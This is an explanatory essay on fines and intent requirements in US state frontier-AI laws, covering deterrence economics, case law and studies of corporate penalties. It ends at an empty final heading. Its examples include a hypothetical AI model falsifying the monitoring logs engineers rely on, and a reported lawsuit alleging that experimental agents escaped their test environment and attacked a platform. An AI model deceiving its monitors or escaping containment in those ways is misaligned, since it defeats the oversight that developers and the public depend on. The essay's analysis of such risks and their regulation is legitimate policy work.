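# Penalty size and intent requirements in AI rules: when fines deter well-funded companies

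## What are per-violation fines and intent requirements?

A per-violation fine is a penalty that a court or regulator charges for each separate breach of a rule, usually up to a fixed maximum. An intent requirement means the state must prove that the offender acted carelessly, knowingly or deliberately before it can collect a penalty, or a larger one. US legislatures have used both for decades, in fields including election spending and privacy, and in 2025 and 2026 several states wrote per-violation fines into their first laws on the most capable AI models. A long-standing worry is that a rich company will treat such fines as a cost of doing business, since paying is cheaper than complying when the gain from a violation exceeds the expected penalty. An intent requirement can make this worse, because a company that can afford the fine can also afford lawyers to argue that nobody there meant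 to break the rule.

The AI laws cover frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that borrows heavily from both, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The main duties are largely the same in all three states. A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about the risks or its own compliance. Legislators left the content of the framework mostly to the company. The California bill sets no "particular standards" for these documents, according to the California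 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), so a developer can be fined for breaking commitments it wrote itself.

Suppose an AI company with revenue of $10 billion a year discovers on 1 March that a model it uses internally has been falsifying the logs engineers use to monitor it, outside any test and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under the text of the Californian statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The company files the report on 15 April, 30 days after the 16 March deadline, and nobody is harmed in the meantime.

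### What the state can ask for

A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Some US statutes, such as the Communications Act, call it a forfeiture. Its size need not match anyone's loss, whereas damages compensate a person whom the breach harmed, and the late report caused nobody a loss they could claim in court. Even a victim would struggle to use these laws. The New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private suits, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. California's act has no express bar, but it leaves the civil penalty to the attorney general and gives employees a right to sue over retaliation.

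Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit made from a violation. If the company delayed its report for a month to avoid losing a customer and made $5 million on the contract, disgorgement takes the $5 million and leaves the company roughly where prompt reporting would have left it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Here a judge might order the company to file the report and set up a procedure that gets such findings to its lawyers within a day. The order carries no fine, but defying it is contempt of court, and an order that restricts how a rich company tests its models may well be a greater burden on it than the penalty.

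States usually ask for several remedies at once. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, a civil penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, restitution (the return of money or property to those it came from) and disgorgement (the surrender of any profits). Neither that list nor the title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mentions damages. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, nevertheless described the suit as one for "monetary damages". That is misleading, because to collect the $2,500 penalties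 the state must prove and count violations but need not show what losses the attack caused. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT does ask for damages, alongside civil penalties, an injunction and disgorgement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Four ways to set the ceiling

Most penalty clauses set a maximum and let the court choose an amount up to it. Under California's AI law, the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Laws commonly set the maximum in one of four ways, which produce very different amounts for the late report.

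The simplest kind of fine has a per-violation cap, the most a court can charge for one violation whatever the violator's size. All three state AI laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The total a company could owe also depends on the unit of violation, which is what the law counts as one violation, such as an act, a day, a person affected or a document. One late report would probably count as one act, so a company's first late report would expose it to a fine of at most $1 million.

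A legislature can instead charge by the day. New York does this for a lesser duty, the requirement that large developers file a statement of who owns them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* puts the penalty for not filing at up to $1,000 a day. At that rate the company's thirty days would cost it $30,000, far less than the flat cap. At $100,000 a day the total would pass the cap on the eleventh day. A daily penalty has the advantage of growing with the delay. Under a flat cap, a company that has already missed the deadline has little more to lose by waiting another month, unless the court treats the longer delay as more severe.

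A turnover-based fine is capped at a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), works this way, with a cap of 2% for late notice of a data breach. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the cap is $200 million for the same thirty days.

The remaining method is a multiple of the gain. US law on insider trading allows a civil penalty of up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided. Under the same rule, a company that made $5 million by keeping quiet could be fined up to $15 million. But someone has to measure the gain, and late paperwork often has no obvious one. If a report was late because the engineer who should have sent it was on holiday, the company saved perhaps a few hours of a lawyer's time, and a fine of three times that would be very small. Legislatures therefore often pair a multiple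 or a percentage with a fixed sum and let the court apply whichever is greater.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The government must prove more at each higher level, normally to the civil standard of "more likely than not".

| Rung | What the attorney general must prove about the late report |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | The law covered the incident, and the report arrived after the deadline |
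| Negligence | In addition, a reasonably careful developer would have reported on time |
| Recklessness | Someone responsible saw a serious risk of missing the deadline and carried on regardless |
| Knowledge | Someone responsible knew of the incident and knew that the company had not reported it |
| Wilfulness | Someone responsible also knew that the law required a report, and chose to hold it back |

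California's reporting duty has the lowest intent requirement, since the text attaches no state of mind to a late report. The attorney general needs only the dates of discovery and reporting, and an argument that the falsified logs fit the statutory definition. What the developer knew still matters, however, because the fifteen days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's deadline is 72 hours and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, runs from when the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore discover an incident late and still report on time. The California complaint records OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If accepted, such a claim would push back a deadline that runs from discovery.

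Proving negligence involves evidence about how the company works, for example whether it had a procedure for escalating such findings and whether its competitors do. To prove recklessness or a higher level of intent, the state needs evidence of what particular people were thinking, which mostly means internal messages and testimony. It also has to settle whose state of mind counts. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, but they have disagreed over whether to combine what different employees know. If an engineer knows about the logs but not the deadline, and a lawyer knows about the deadline but not the logs, the company has the required knowledge only if the court combines the two.

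The California complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The difference can matter under a rule with an intent requirement, because ignoring a sign is at least reckless, while missing one is at most negligent. The state has proved neither so far.

Of the terms used for intent, "wilful" varies most in meaning. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a criminal case about splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank's reporting duty, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a civil case about credit reports, it held that reckless disregard of the law was enough. Florida's consumer protection statute sets a still lower bar, treating a violation as wilful if the person knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is close to ordinary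 negligence. Judging how hard a case will be therefore requires reading the statute's definition, and often the case law too.

A law can make intent a condition of any penalty or an aggravator that increases the penalty, and this choice matters as much as the level of intent required. If intent is a condition, the state must prove the required state of mind to impose any penalty. If it is an aggravator, any violation brings a base penalty, and proof of the required state of mind brings a larger one. Suppose the required level is knowledge, and a company reports late after the finding about the logs sat unread in a manager's inbox until April. If knowledge is a condition, the company pays nothing. If it is an aggravator, with a ceiling of $1 million for any late report and, say, $10 million for a knowing one, the state can collect up to $1 million by proving only the dates, then decide whether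 the larger penalty is worth the effort of proving knowledge.

The two suits against OpenAI treat intent differently. Florida's penalty is up to $10,000 per *wilful* violation, so the state must prove some fault to collect anything, even if Florida's definition sets the bar low. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* includes the word "wilful", but PPC Land's report omits it. California's Unfair Competition Law, the basis for Bonta's $2,500, requires no proof of intent, but a court may consider wilfulness and the defendant's net worth when setting the amount. Wilfulness can therefore raise the penalty, which probably explains why the complaint uses the word "knowingly" in its second paragraph even though it doesn't need to.

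A single statute can also set different intent requirements for different violations. SB 53 punishes a late report regardless of fault, but it excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because both conditions must be met, an honest but careless falsehood is still punishable, so the standard is close to negligence. The Assembly committee lists this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

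### What counts as well-funded

A company is well funded, for the purpose of judging a fine, if it can pay the maximum out of ordinary revenue and can also pay for a long defence. The large developers in the state AI laws qualify almost by definition. In California, and in New York since the amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a developer counts as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, and the Californian statute uses the term "well-resourced" for such developers. A $1 million cap is 0.2% of $500 million, or about seventeen and a half hours of revenue. For the company in the example, it is 0.01%, or 53 minutes. The version of SB 53 that first passed the Assembly committee had a $10 million maximum and a $100 million revenue threshold, so a company just over the threshold risked up to 10% of a year's revenue for one violation. The amendments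 cut that share by a factor of fifty.

California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but according to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large developers face the civil penalty.

A company's ability to pay for a defence matters well before trial. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, whom Barmann quotes, says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. Whoever is right, state staff must spend time on each disputed document, and proving a violation that depends on someone's state of mind takes many more documents than proving one that depends on two dates.

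### Why look at campaign finance, securities and data protection

The AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and Illinois's starts a year later. Campaign finance, securities and data protection laws are useful comparisons because they also rely on disclosure. Campaigns report their donors, listed companies report their finances, and companies that lose personal data report the breach. These laws also apply to well-funded organisations, and their enforcement records are long enough to study, going back to the 1930s for US securities law, the 1970s for US federal campaign finance law and 2018 for the GDPR.

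None of these areas of law is a close match for AI regulation. A campaign committee may exist for a single election and wants a seat more than a profit, whereas an AI developer expects to deal with the same regulator for years. Campaigns also mostly have to report sums of money, which are easier to check than a judgement that a model has raised the risk of catastrophe. In securities cases, a false statement tends to move a share price, so economists can estimate the loss, and investors bring their own suits alongside the regulator's. Data protection comes nearest because it involves large technology companies and a deadline for reporting incidents, but breaches are common and the people whose records leak can complain. When a model falsifies its logs inside a company's own systems, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. The state may hear of it only from the developer or an employee,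 so SB 53 protects staff who report such dangers.

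## How large must a fine be to outweigh the gain from breaking a rule?

A company that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a violation with what it expects to pay for it. The standard treatment is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of a 1968 article in which the economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk. Suppose a violation brings a gain G, and the company later pays a fine F with probability p. With probability p the company ends up with G − F, and otherwise it keeps all of G. A risk-neutral company treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as no better or worse than a certain loss of $1 million, so it looks only at the average of the two outcomes:

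p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F

A violation is no longer profitable once the expected penalty, p × F, is at least the gain G, where p is the probability of being fined and F is the size of the fine. The fine must therefore be at least G/p.

F is the total the company pays because of the violation, including any disgorgement. Disgorgement alone removes the temptation only if p is 1, because a company that returns its profit when caught and otherwise keeps it can't lose by trying. A penalty at the threefold cap for insider trading outweighs the gain if traders pay more than one time in three, or more than one time in four if the court also orders disgorgement.

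The chance that a violator pays, p, is lower than the chance of detection, because after detecting a violation the regulator still has to decide to bring a case, win or settle it, and collect the money. Suppose a regulator detects half of all violations, pursues two thirds of those, and collects in three quarters of the cases it pursues. Then p is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four. Three in four violators pay nothing, even though none of those rates looks bad for an enforcement agency. An intent requirement lowers p further because the regulator has more to prove.

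Real values of p are hard to find. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, cite an estimate that only a third of frauds by large listed companies are detected. At that rate, a fine would have to be three times the gain even if companies paid a fine for every detected fraud. But companies try to hide fraud, whereas anyone can see that a company has failed to publish a required document. The same company's chance of being caught can therefore be close to 1 for breaching one duty and very low for breaching another.

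### A worked example

If a company gains $10 million by breaking a rule and has a one-in-four chance of paying a fine, the fine must be at least $40 million to cancel the gain on average. With a $40 million fine, the company keeps $10 million in three cases out of four and loses a net $30 million in the fourth, which averages out to zero. A $25 million fine would leave the company $3.75 million ahead on average.

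Now suppose the case takes five years and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, meaning that it values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today. The required fine grows by a factor of 1.1 for each year of delay:

F ≥ G × (1 + r)^t / p = $10 million × 1.61 / 0.25 ≈ $64 million

Here r is the discount rate and t the number of years. If the fine stayed at $40 million, the company would value it at about $25 million today, and the violation would be worth roughly $3.8 million to the company. Delay therefore saves the defendant money, apart from any chance that the case collapses in the meantime. Charging interest from the date of the violation would cancel this effect. The calculation assumes that the gain arrives all at once. If the profit also arrived over five years, the fine would not need to be raised as much.

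When the law caps the fine per violation, the same arithmetic gives the largest gain the fine can outweigh. The state AI laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A fine of that size outweighs a gain of up to $250,000 if the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, or about $155,000 if it also pays five years later. Better enforcement can raise those figures to at most $1 million, so the fine could not outweigh a $10 million gain from a single violation even if the regulator caught every offender on the first day.

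### Gain or harm as the yardstick

A legislature can instead base the fine on the harm, H, and set F at H/p. The expected penalty then equals the harm, and a company breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. Suppose the company again stands to gain $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of being fined. A violation that does $30 million of harm would carry a fine of $120 million, and the company would obey. If the harm were $6 million, the fine would be $24 million, and the company would break the rule because it would expect to come out $4 million ahead after the penalty.

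Economists tend to regard that second result as a success. Becker defines an offence's net harm to society as the victims' harm minus the offender's gain, so society benefits from a violation when the gain exceeds the harm. Many people would object to counting illegal profit as a social benefit, and lawmakers who ban something outright rarely mean to let companies do it for a fee. Harm-based fines suit conduct that is sometimes worth the damage, such as a power station exceeding an emissions limit for a day to keep a hospital running. Gain-based fines suit rules that everyone should always follow. They also suit cases where the gain is easier to measure than the harm, such as insider trading, where brokers' records show the profit but the losses are spread across many anonymous sellers.

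When the harm from a violation exceeds the gain, a fine based on either one deters, provided the court measures correctly. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) examines what happens when the court makes errors. If a violation brings in $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, a gain-based fine leaves the offender $50 ahead, so it fails to deter whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A harm-based fine tolerates much larger errors, because when the harm is far above the gain, even a bad underestimate of the harm will usually still exceed the gain.

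They quantified this by simulating a million people, each deciding whether to commit an act whose gain and harm varied independently between $1 and $100. When gain and harm were each measured to within a dollar, social welfare (total gains minus total harms) was 32% below its best possible level under gain-based liability and less than 1% below it under harm-based liability. When the error in measuring harm grew to $25, welfare under harm-based liability was still within 4% of the best possible level.

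The gap is so large because Polinsky and Shavell set gain-based liability equal to the measured gain, which leaves no margin for error. If a company has an even chance of paying a fine of three times the measured gain, the fine still equals the true gain on average when the court underestimates that gain by a third. Their result is therefore a good reason not to rely on disgorgement alone, but a weaker reason to avoid the multiples that statutes use.

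Harm-based fines are hard to set for breaches of duties to file or report. The late report in the earlier example hurt nobody, so a fine based on actual harm would be zero, and the court would have to use expected harm instead. If a missing report raised the chance of a $10 billion accident by one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $1 million. If the company had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the right fine would be $4 million. But nobody could defend the one-in-ten-thousand figure in court. That is probably the best argument for a fixed fine, because the court would not have to estimate the risk, though the legislature would have to guess a single amount that suits every case.

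Admati and colleagues are less favourable to harm-based fines. In their model, a company sets its manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. They show that when misconduct remains profitable despite the fines, basing fines on harm instead of profit can lead to more harm. Polinsky and Shavell consider fines that would be large enough if the court measured correctly, while Admati and colleagues assume that enforcement is too weak to deter. The second assumption is more realistic for a regulator working under a low cap.

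### Do rich companies need bigger fines?

The company's wealth doesn't appear in the condition p × F ≥ G, so two companies with the same gain and the same chance of paying need the same fine, even if one has two hundred times the other's revenue. This is strongly counterintuitive, mostly because we tend to think about people. A $200 speeding ticket hurts a cleaner more than a surgeon because the cleaner has to give up something more important to pay it. A company doesn't value its billionth dollar less than its first in that way, and shareholders who own small pieces of many companies have little reason to be cautious about any one of them.

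Comparing a fine with a company's hourly revenue is therefore less informative than it looks. A $1 million penalty can outweigh the gain from a late report even for a company that takes in more than that every hour, if filing late saved only an afternoon of a lawyer's time. A company's wealth matters if it comes with a larger G, a lower p or a weaker link between the fine and the people who make the decision, as it usually does.

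The gain from breaking a rule grows with the size of the company. Skipping a safeguard that costs 0.1% of a company's budget saves $50,000 on a budget of $50 million and $10 million on a budget of $10 billion. Admati and two colleagues cite an estimate by one of them, Atkinson, that the largest violations of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, remain profitable even after the companies pay the fines.

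A rich company can also lower p. Admati and colleagues list the resources of large corporations among the main reasons for weak deterrence, because a government agency with a smaller budget may find the case too costly to pursue. If a strong defence halves the chance of paying in the worked example, from one in four to one in eight, the fine needed to deter the violation doubles to $80 million.

The people who choose to break a rule are often not the ones who pay the fine. An executive whose bonus depends on launching a product in March collects it in March, while the fine arrives years later and comes out of the shareholders' money. Regulators can fine the executive as well, but Admati and colleagues show how a company can offset that fine by giving the manager a larger stake in the profits, or by covering the fine through an indemnity or insurance. In their model, changes to managers' pay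 can undo much or even all of the effect of a higher fine. This result is theoretical and holds while misconduct is still profitable for shareholders. Once the expected penalty exceeds the gain, a board that wants to maximise profit has no reason to pay anyone to take the risk.

A turnover-based fine can be seen as a rough correction for all this. The GDPR's maximum fine for a late breach notice, $200 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, outweighs a $10 million gain if the chance of paying it is more than one in twenty. The same maximum is far too high for a violation worth $10,000, so courts or regulators must be willing to set most fines well below it.

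### Fines as prices

Companies are said to treat small fines as a price. The legal scholar Robert Cooter made that complaint precise in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), where he defined a price as what someone pays to do something the law permits and a sanction as what someone suffers for doing something it forbids. A road toll is a price and a speeding fine is a sanction, even if the amounts are the same.

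Prices and sanctions affect incentives differently. If a company must pay $1,000 for each day of delay, its costs rise smoothly, and it files its report on whichever day suits it best. Under a sanction, its costs jump as soon as it breaks the rule. If the jump is far larger than anything the company could gain, lawmakers don't need to know the gain precisely, because a fine of $40 million would get the report filed on time just as a fine of $60 million would. The economics site Living Economics, summarising Cooter, concludes that choosing the right standard may matter more than the size of the penalty, because most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable sanction. It adds that some will treat the sanction as a price and discount it by the chance of being caught, which a company with a legal department is well placed to do. If the gain is $10 million, a $1 million fine is too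 small to change the company's decision, even if the statute calls it a sanction.

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a price comes from Israeli day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten minutes late or more, and added it to the monthly bill. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine. Averaging the published figures for each centre gives these results:

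| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine ended. The condition p × F ≥ G explains part of this. Detection was nearly certain, since teachers already wrote down the names of late parents. But a babysitter in Haifa cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine was roughly what half an hour of childcare cost, and was unlikely to deter many parents. The condition doesn't explain why lateness rose, because the fine made each late pick-up slightly more expensive.

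Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed what parents believed. The contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents who were often late might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Then the centre posted a notice setting the consequence at 10 shekels. On this account, the fine lowered the penalty parents expected. Alternatively, parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teacher and stopped feeling guilty once they were paying. The data fit both explanations. Gneezy and Rustichini add that a very large fine would probably stop lateness altogether.

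Some economists doubted the data. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and he was unable to speak to the teachers, according to a critique partly reprinted in 2005 by Econlib, an economics site. The blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) includes a doubt from Nick Brown, who thought it odd that the number of children in each centre apparently never changed in 20 weeks. A reader replied that the paper gives only one enrolment figure per centre, which may be loose reporting.

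Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, responded to Rubinstein by repeating the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks. They recorded each family separately, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose again in the six centres with a fine and rose further after the fine ended, with the largest increase among families who had already often been late. The repeat adds some support, but the same researchers ran both studies, and the second exists only as a short report that gives two different weeks for the start of the fine. Another reader of the 2024 post quotes a survey experiment with the opposite result, in which online workers who imagined facing a fine said they would be late less often and went back to their old answers once it ended. The survey doesn't settle the matter either, because what people say they would do is weak evidence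 of what they do.

The information effect is the most likely to carry over to companies. A per-violation cap lets a company know the worst it faces under the penalty clause, much as the notice did for the parents. But a company with good lawyers would have worked out its exposure anyway, and $2.70 fines on parents are very different from corporate penalties. The study is better evidence that a small fine can fail to deter than that it will make companies behave worse.

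### When no company could pay for the harm

If a violation could cause more damage than everything the company owns is worth, the company cannot pay a fine equal to the harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) uses the term for one of the standard weaknesses of making injurers pay. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

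Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. A $60 million test would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so the test is worth doing. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million, and it does better by skipping the test. Raising the penalty for the accident from $100 billion to $500 billion wouldn't change this, because the accident would already bankrupt the company. Better detection wouldn't help either, since the example already assumes perfect detection.

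The regulator can solve this problem by fining the company for skipping the test. Skipping it gains the company $40 million, which is the $60 million it saves minus the $20 million it risks. If the regulator has an even chance of catching and fining the company (p = 0.5), a penalty of $80 million, or 0.4% of the company's value, is enough to cancel that gain. The regulator can also check for a missing test at any time, without waiting for a disaster, which makes p easier to raise. Frontier AI laws take the same approach by attaching penalties to safety documents and incident reports long before any catastrophe.

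Fining a company for missing a particular step gives it a reason to complete that step, whether or not the step does any good. If the company instead had to pay for all the harm it causes, it would have a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution itself. A regulator that fines missed steps therefore needs to know which steps matter, and in a new industry it may not.

A company's debt and legal structure can make fines a weaker deterrent. Admati and colleagues point to research showing that companies already in debt have strong incentives to borrow more, which can limit how large a later fine can be. They also name limited liability and bankruptcy protection among the reasons that penalties deter less than they should. In theory, a company could run its riskiest activities through a subsidiary with so few assets that even an ordinary accident could cost more than the subsidiary could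 pay.

### Certainty and severity in the research

The expected fine is the probability of conviction, p, multiplied by the size of the fine, F, so doubling either has the same effect on a risk-neutral company. Raising p requires paying for more inspectors, while raising F in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker noted that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders therefore combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine. In practice, legal caps and bankruptcy limit how large a fine can be. Becker also reported that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and that two early studies of serious crimes in US states mostly supported this view. In Becker's framework, this means that offenders like risk. Those studies covered crimes such as robbery and burglary, and it is not obvious that the same holds for a board of directors.

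Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews a large body of research on individuals and concludes that the threat of sanctions often changes behaviour. Tyler studies perceived risk, which may be far from the actual risk. van Rooij, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, makes the same point about corporate offenders, who tend not to know how likely or severe punishment is. Informing them can backfire if they learn that punishment is rare.

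The research on companies is thinner and its results are weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offending. The effects of punitive sanctions leaned towards deterrence, but few were statistically significant. Regulatory policy, which covers inspections and agency resources, had a consistent effect only on individuals, and its effects on companies went in both directions. The least rigorous study designs were the most likely to show that a measure worked, so even the modest average effects may be overstated.

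*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) reported a somewhat clearer result from 58 studies. Among measures tried alone, only regulatory policy had a significant effect at company level, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred consistently. Braithwaite's commentary on that paper, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), stresses inspections, which deter by making detection more likely, and favours mixing measures. The evidence therefore slightly favours certainty of punishment over severity for companies too.

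Newer work has not replaced these estimates. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned an updated statistical review in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, which a public database of evidence reviews lists as ongoing. The newest review, by Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, covers studies that follow corporate offending over time and describes them in words instead of pooling their results into one estimate. Part of the difficulty is a lack of basic data. According to *Building Better Compliance*, a Texas Law Review article, the United States does not routinely collect figures on corporate compliance comparable to its crime statistics, and enforcement still runs largely on "aphorisms and hunches".

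The weak results for punitive sanctions may reflect fines that were too small, rather than show that large fines don't work. Simpson and colleagues note that companies generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. If most of the penalties in these studies were well below G/p, a risk-neutral company would have had little reason to respond to them, and the studies would show a small effect even if a fine several times larger would have deterred. Inspections could still have helped under these conditions, since an inspector who finds a fault can order the company to fix it.

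## How does an intent requirement change the chance of being fined?

An intent requirement adds one more stage at which the state's case can fail. The chance that a violator pays, p, is the product of five smaller chances, each of which assumes that the case has got that far:

p = P(detected) × P(case brought) × P(act proved) × P(state of mind proved) × P(fine collected)

Under strict liability the government doesn't have to prove the company's state of mind, so the factor for proving it equals 1. In the earlier example, a company had a one-in-four chance of being fined, so the fine had to be $40 million to offset a $10 million gain. If the agency must also prove intent, and can do so in one in five of the cases it would otherwise win, the chance drops to one in twenty and the fine has to rise to $200 million.

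The requirement also reduces the number of cases an agency brings. Suppose an agency knows of 100 late reports and has 5,000 staff hours to spend on them. If it only has to prove that a report was filed after its due date, each case might take 100 hours, so it could bring 50. If it also has to prove what managers knew, each case might take 1,000 hours, so it could bring five. It would pick the five with the most damaging emails and might win four. That is an 80% win rate, but only four of the 100 violators would be fined, compared with up to 50 without the intent requirement.

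Even after an agency has found a violation and set a fine, the government may have to prove its case again to collect. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can order a forfeiture from anyone who "willfully or repeatedly" breaks the Communications Act or the FCC's rules. In 2024 it ordered four mobile carriers to pay about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure in June 2026 because the orders are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a company can ignore an order until the Department of Justice wins a fresh jury trial, in which the FCC's findings carry no weight. The Department has five years to sue, and no interest accrues in the meantime. At a 10% discount rate, paying AT&T's $57 million fine five years late would cost the company about $35 million in today's money. The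 four carriers paid before appealing, partly because they did not want to defy their main regulator. The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to be sued.

### Condition or aggravator

Suppose the agency has a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation and proving the act, and a further 0.2 chance of proving intent once it has done so. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the other stages. If the fine is $1 million and intent is a condition of any penalty, the expected penalty is

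0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million = $100,000

If the law instead charges $1 million for any violation and triples it for intent, the expected penalty is

0.5 × (0.8 × $1 million + 0.2 × $3 million) = $700,000

Most of the difference comes from the base penalty, which accounts for $500,000 of the $700,000 expected penalty. Washington State's campaign finance law also has a base penalty that triples for intentional violations. A law that required intent for any fine would need a $7 million fine to produce the same expected penalty.

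The gap also affects settlements, which end most cases. Once the agency can prove the act, a company has a 20% chance of losing $1 million if the fine requires intent, so it should offer no more than $200,000 plus its trial costs. If intent only raises the fine, the company's expected loss at trial is $1.4 million.

Deliberate violations usually leave more evidence than careless ones, so a single figure for the chance of proving intent would hide the difference between them. The table assumes that the agency can prove intent in 40% of deliberate violations and, because courts sometimes misread the evidence, in 5% of careless ones.

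| Expected penalty | Careless violation | Deliberate violation |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, only if the state proves intent | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| $1 million for any violation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 million for any violation, tripled for intent | $550,000 | $900,000 |

The main advantage of requiring intent is that it best separates deliberate from careless companies, with an expected penalty eight times as high for the deliberate one. But a company planning a violation worth $300,000 would go ahead under this rule, while either of the other two would deter it. The drawback of those two rules is that the careless company pays a lot more.

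### Proving what a company knew

The state has to show what particular employees knew and then attribute that knowledge to the company. Courts have disagreed about what to do when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case, a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals. The appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. In a 2010 civil case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, another appeals court refused to establish a company's knowledge by combining pieces of information that were innocent separately. In the earlier example, where an engineer and a lawyer each knew half of what mattered, the company would have knowledge under the 1987 approach but might not under the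 2010 one. Large companies routinely keep such information in separate departments, so the 2010 approach favours them.

Many civil statutes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. One is the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly bill the US government falsely. The Supreme Court recently explained what "knowingly" covers in a case about pharmacy prices, and a later order in that case, on Justia, lists three ways to prove it. A company acted knowingly if it actually knew that its prices were wrong, if it was aware of a substantial risk that they were wrong and intentionally avoided finding out, or if it was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submitted the claims anyway. All three require awareness, so a company whose staff never suspected anything, because nobody had set up a system that would raise suspicion, was at most negligent.

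Legal advice can also be a defence. A company that told its lawyers all the relevant facts, received an opinion that its plan was lawful, and followed it in good faith can argue that it did not knowingly break the law. To do so, it usually has to disclose the advice, which lets the state see documents that would otherwise be off limits. A $50,000 opinion costs little for a company that expects to gain millions, but small firms are less likely to buy one. Courts also consider the quality of the advice. In the *Safeco* litigation, the appeals court warned that "creative lawyering that provides indefensible answers" would not ordinarily protect an insurer.

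The remaining evidence of intent is mostly internal documents. An email in which a manager writes that a report is due but should wait until after a product launch can prove intent. Without such an email, the state has to infer intent from circumstances, such as a pattern of delays that always suited the company.

### When it pays not to look

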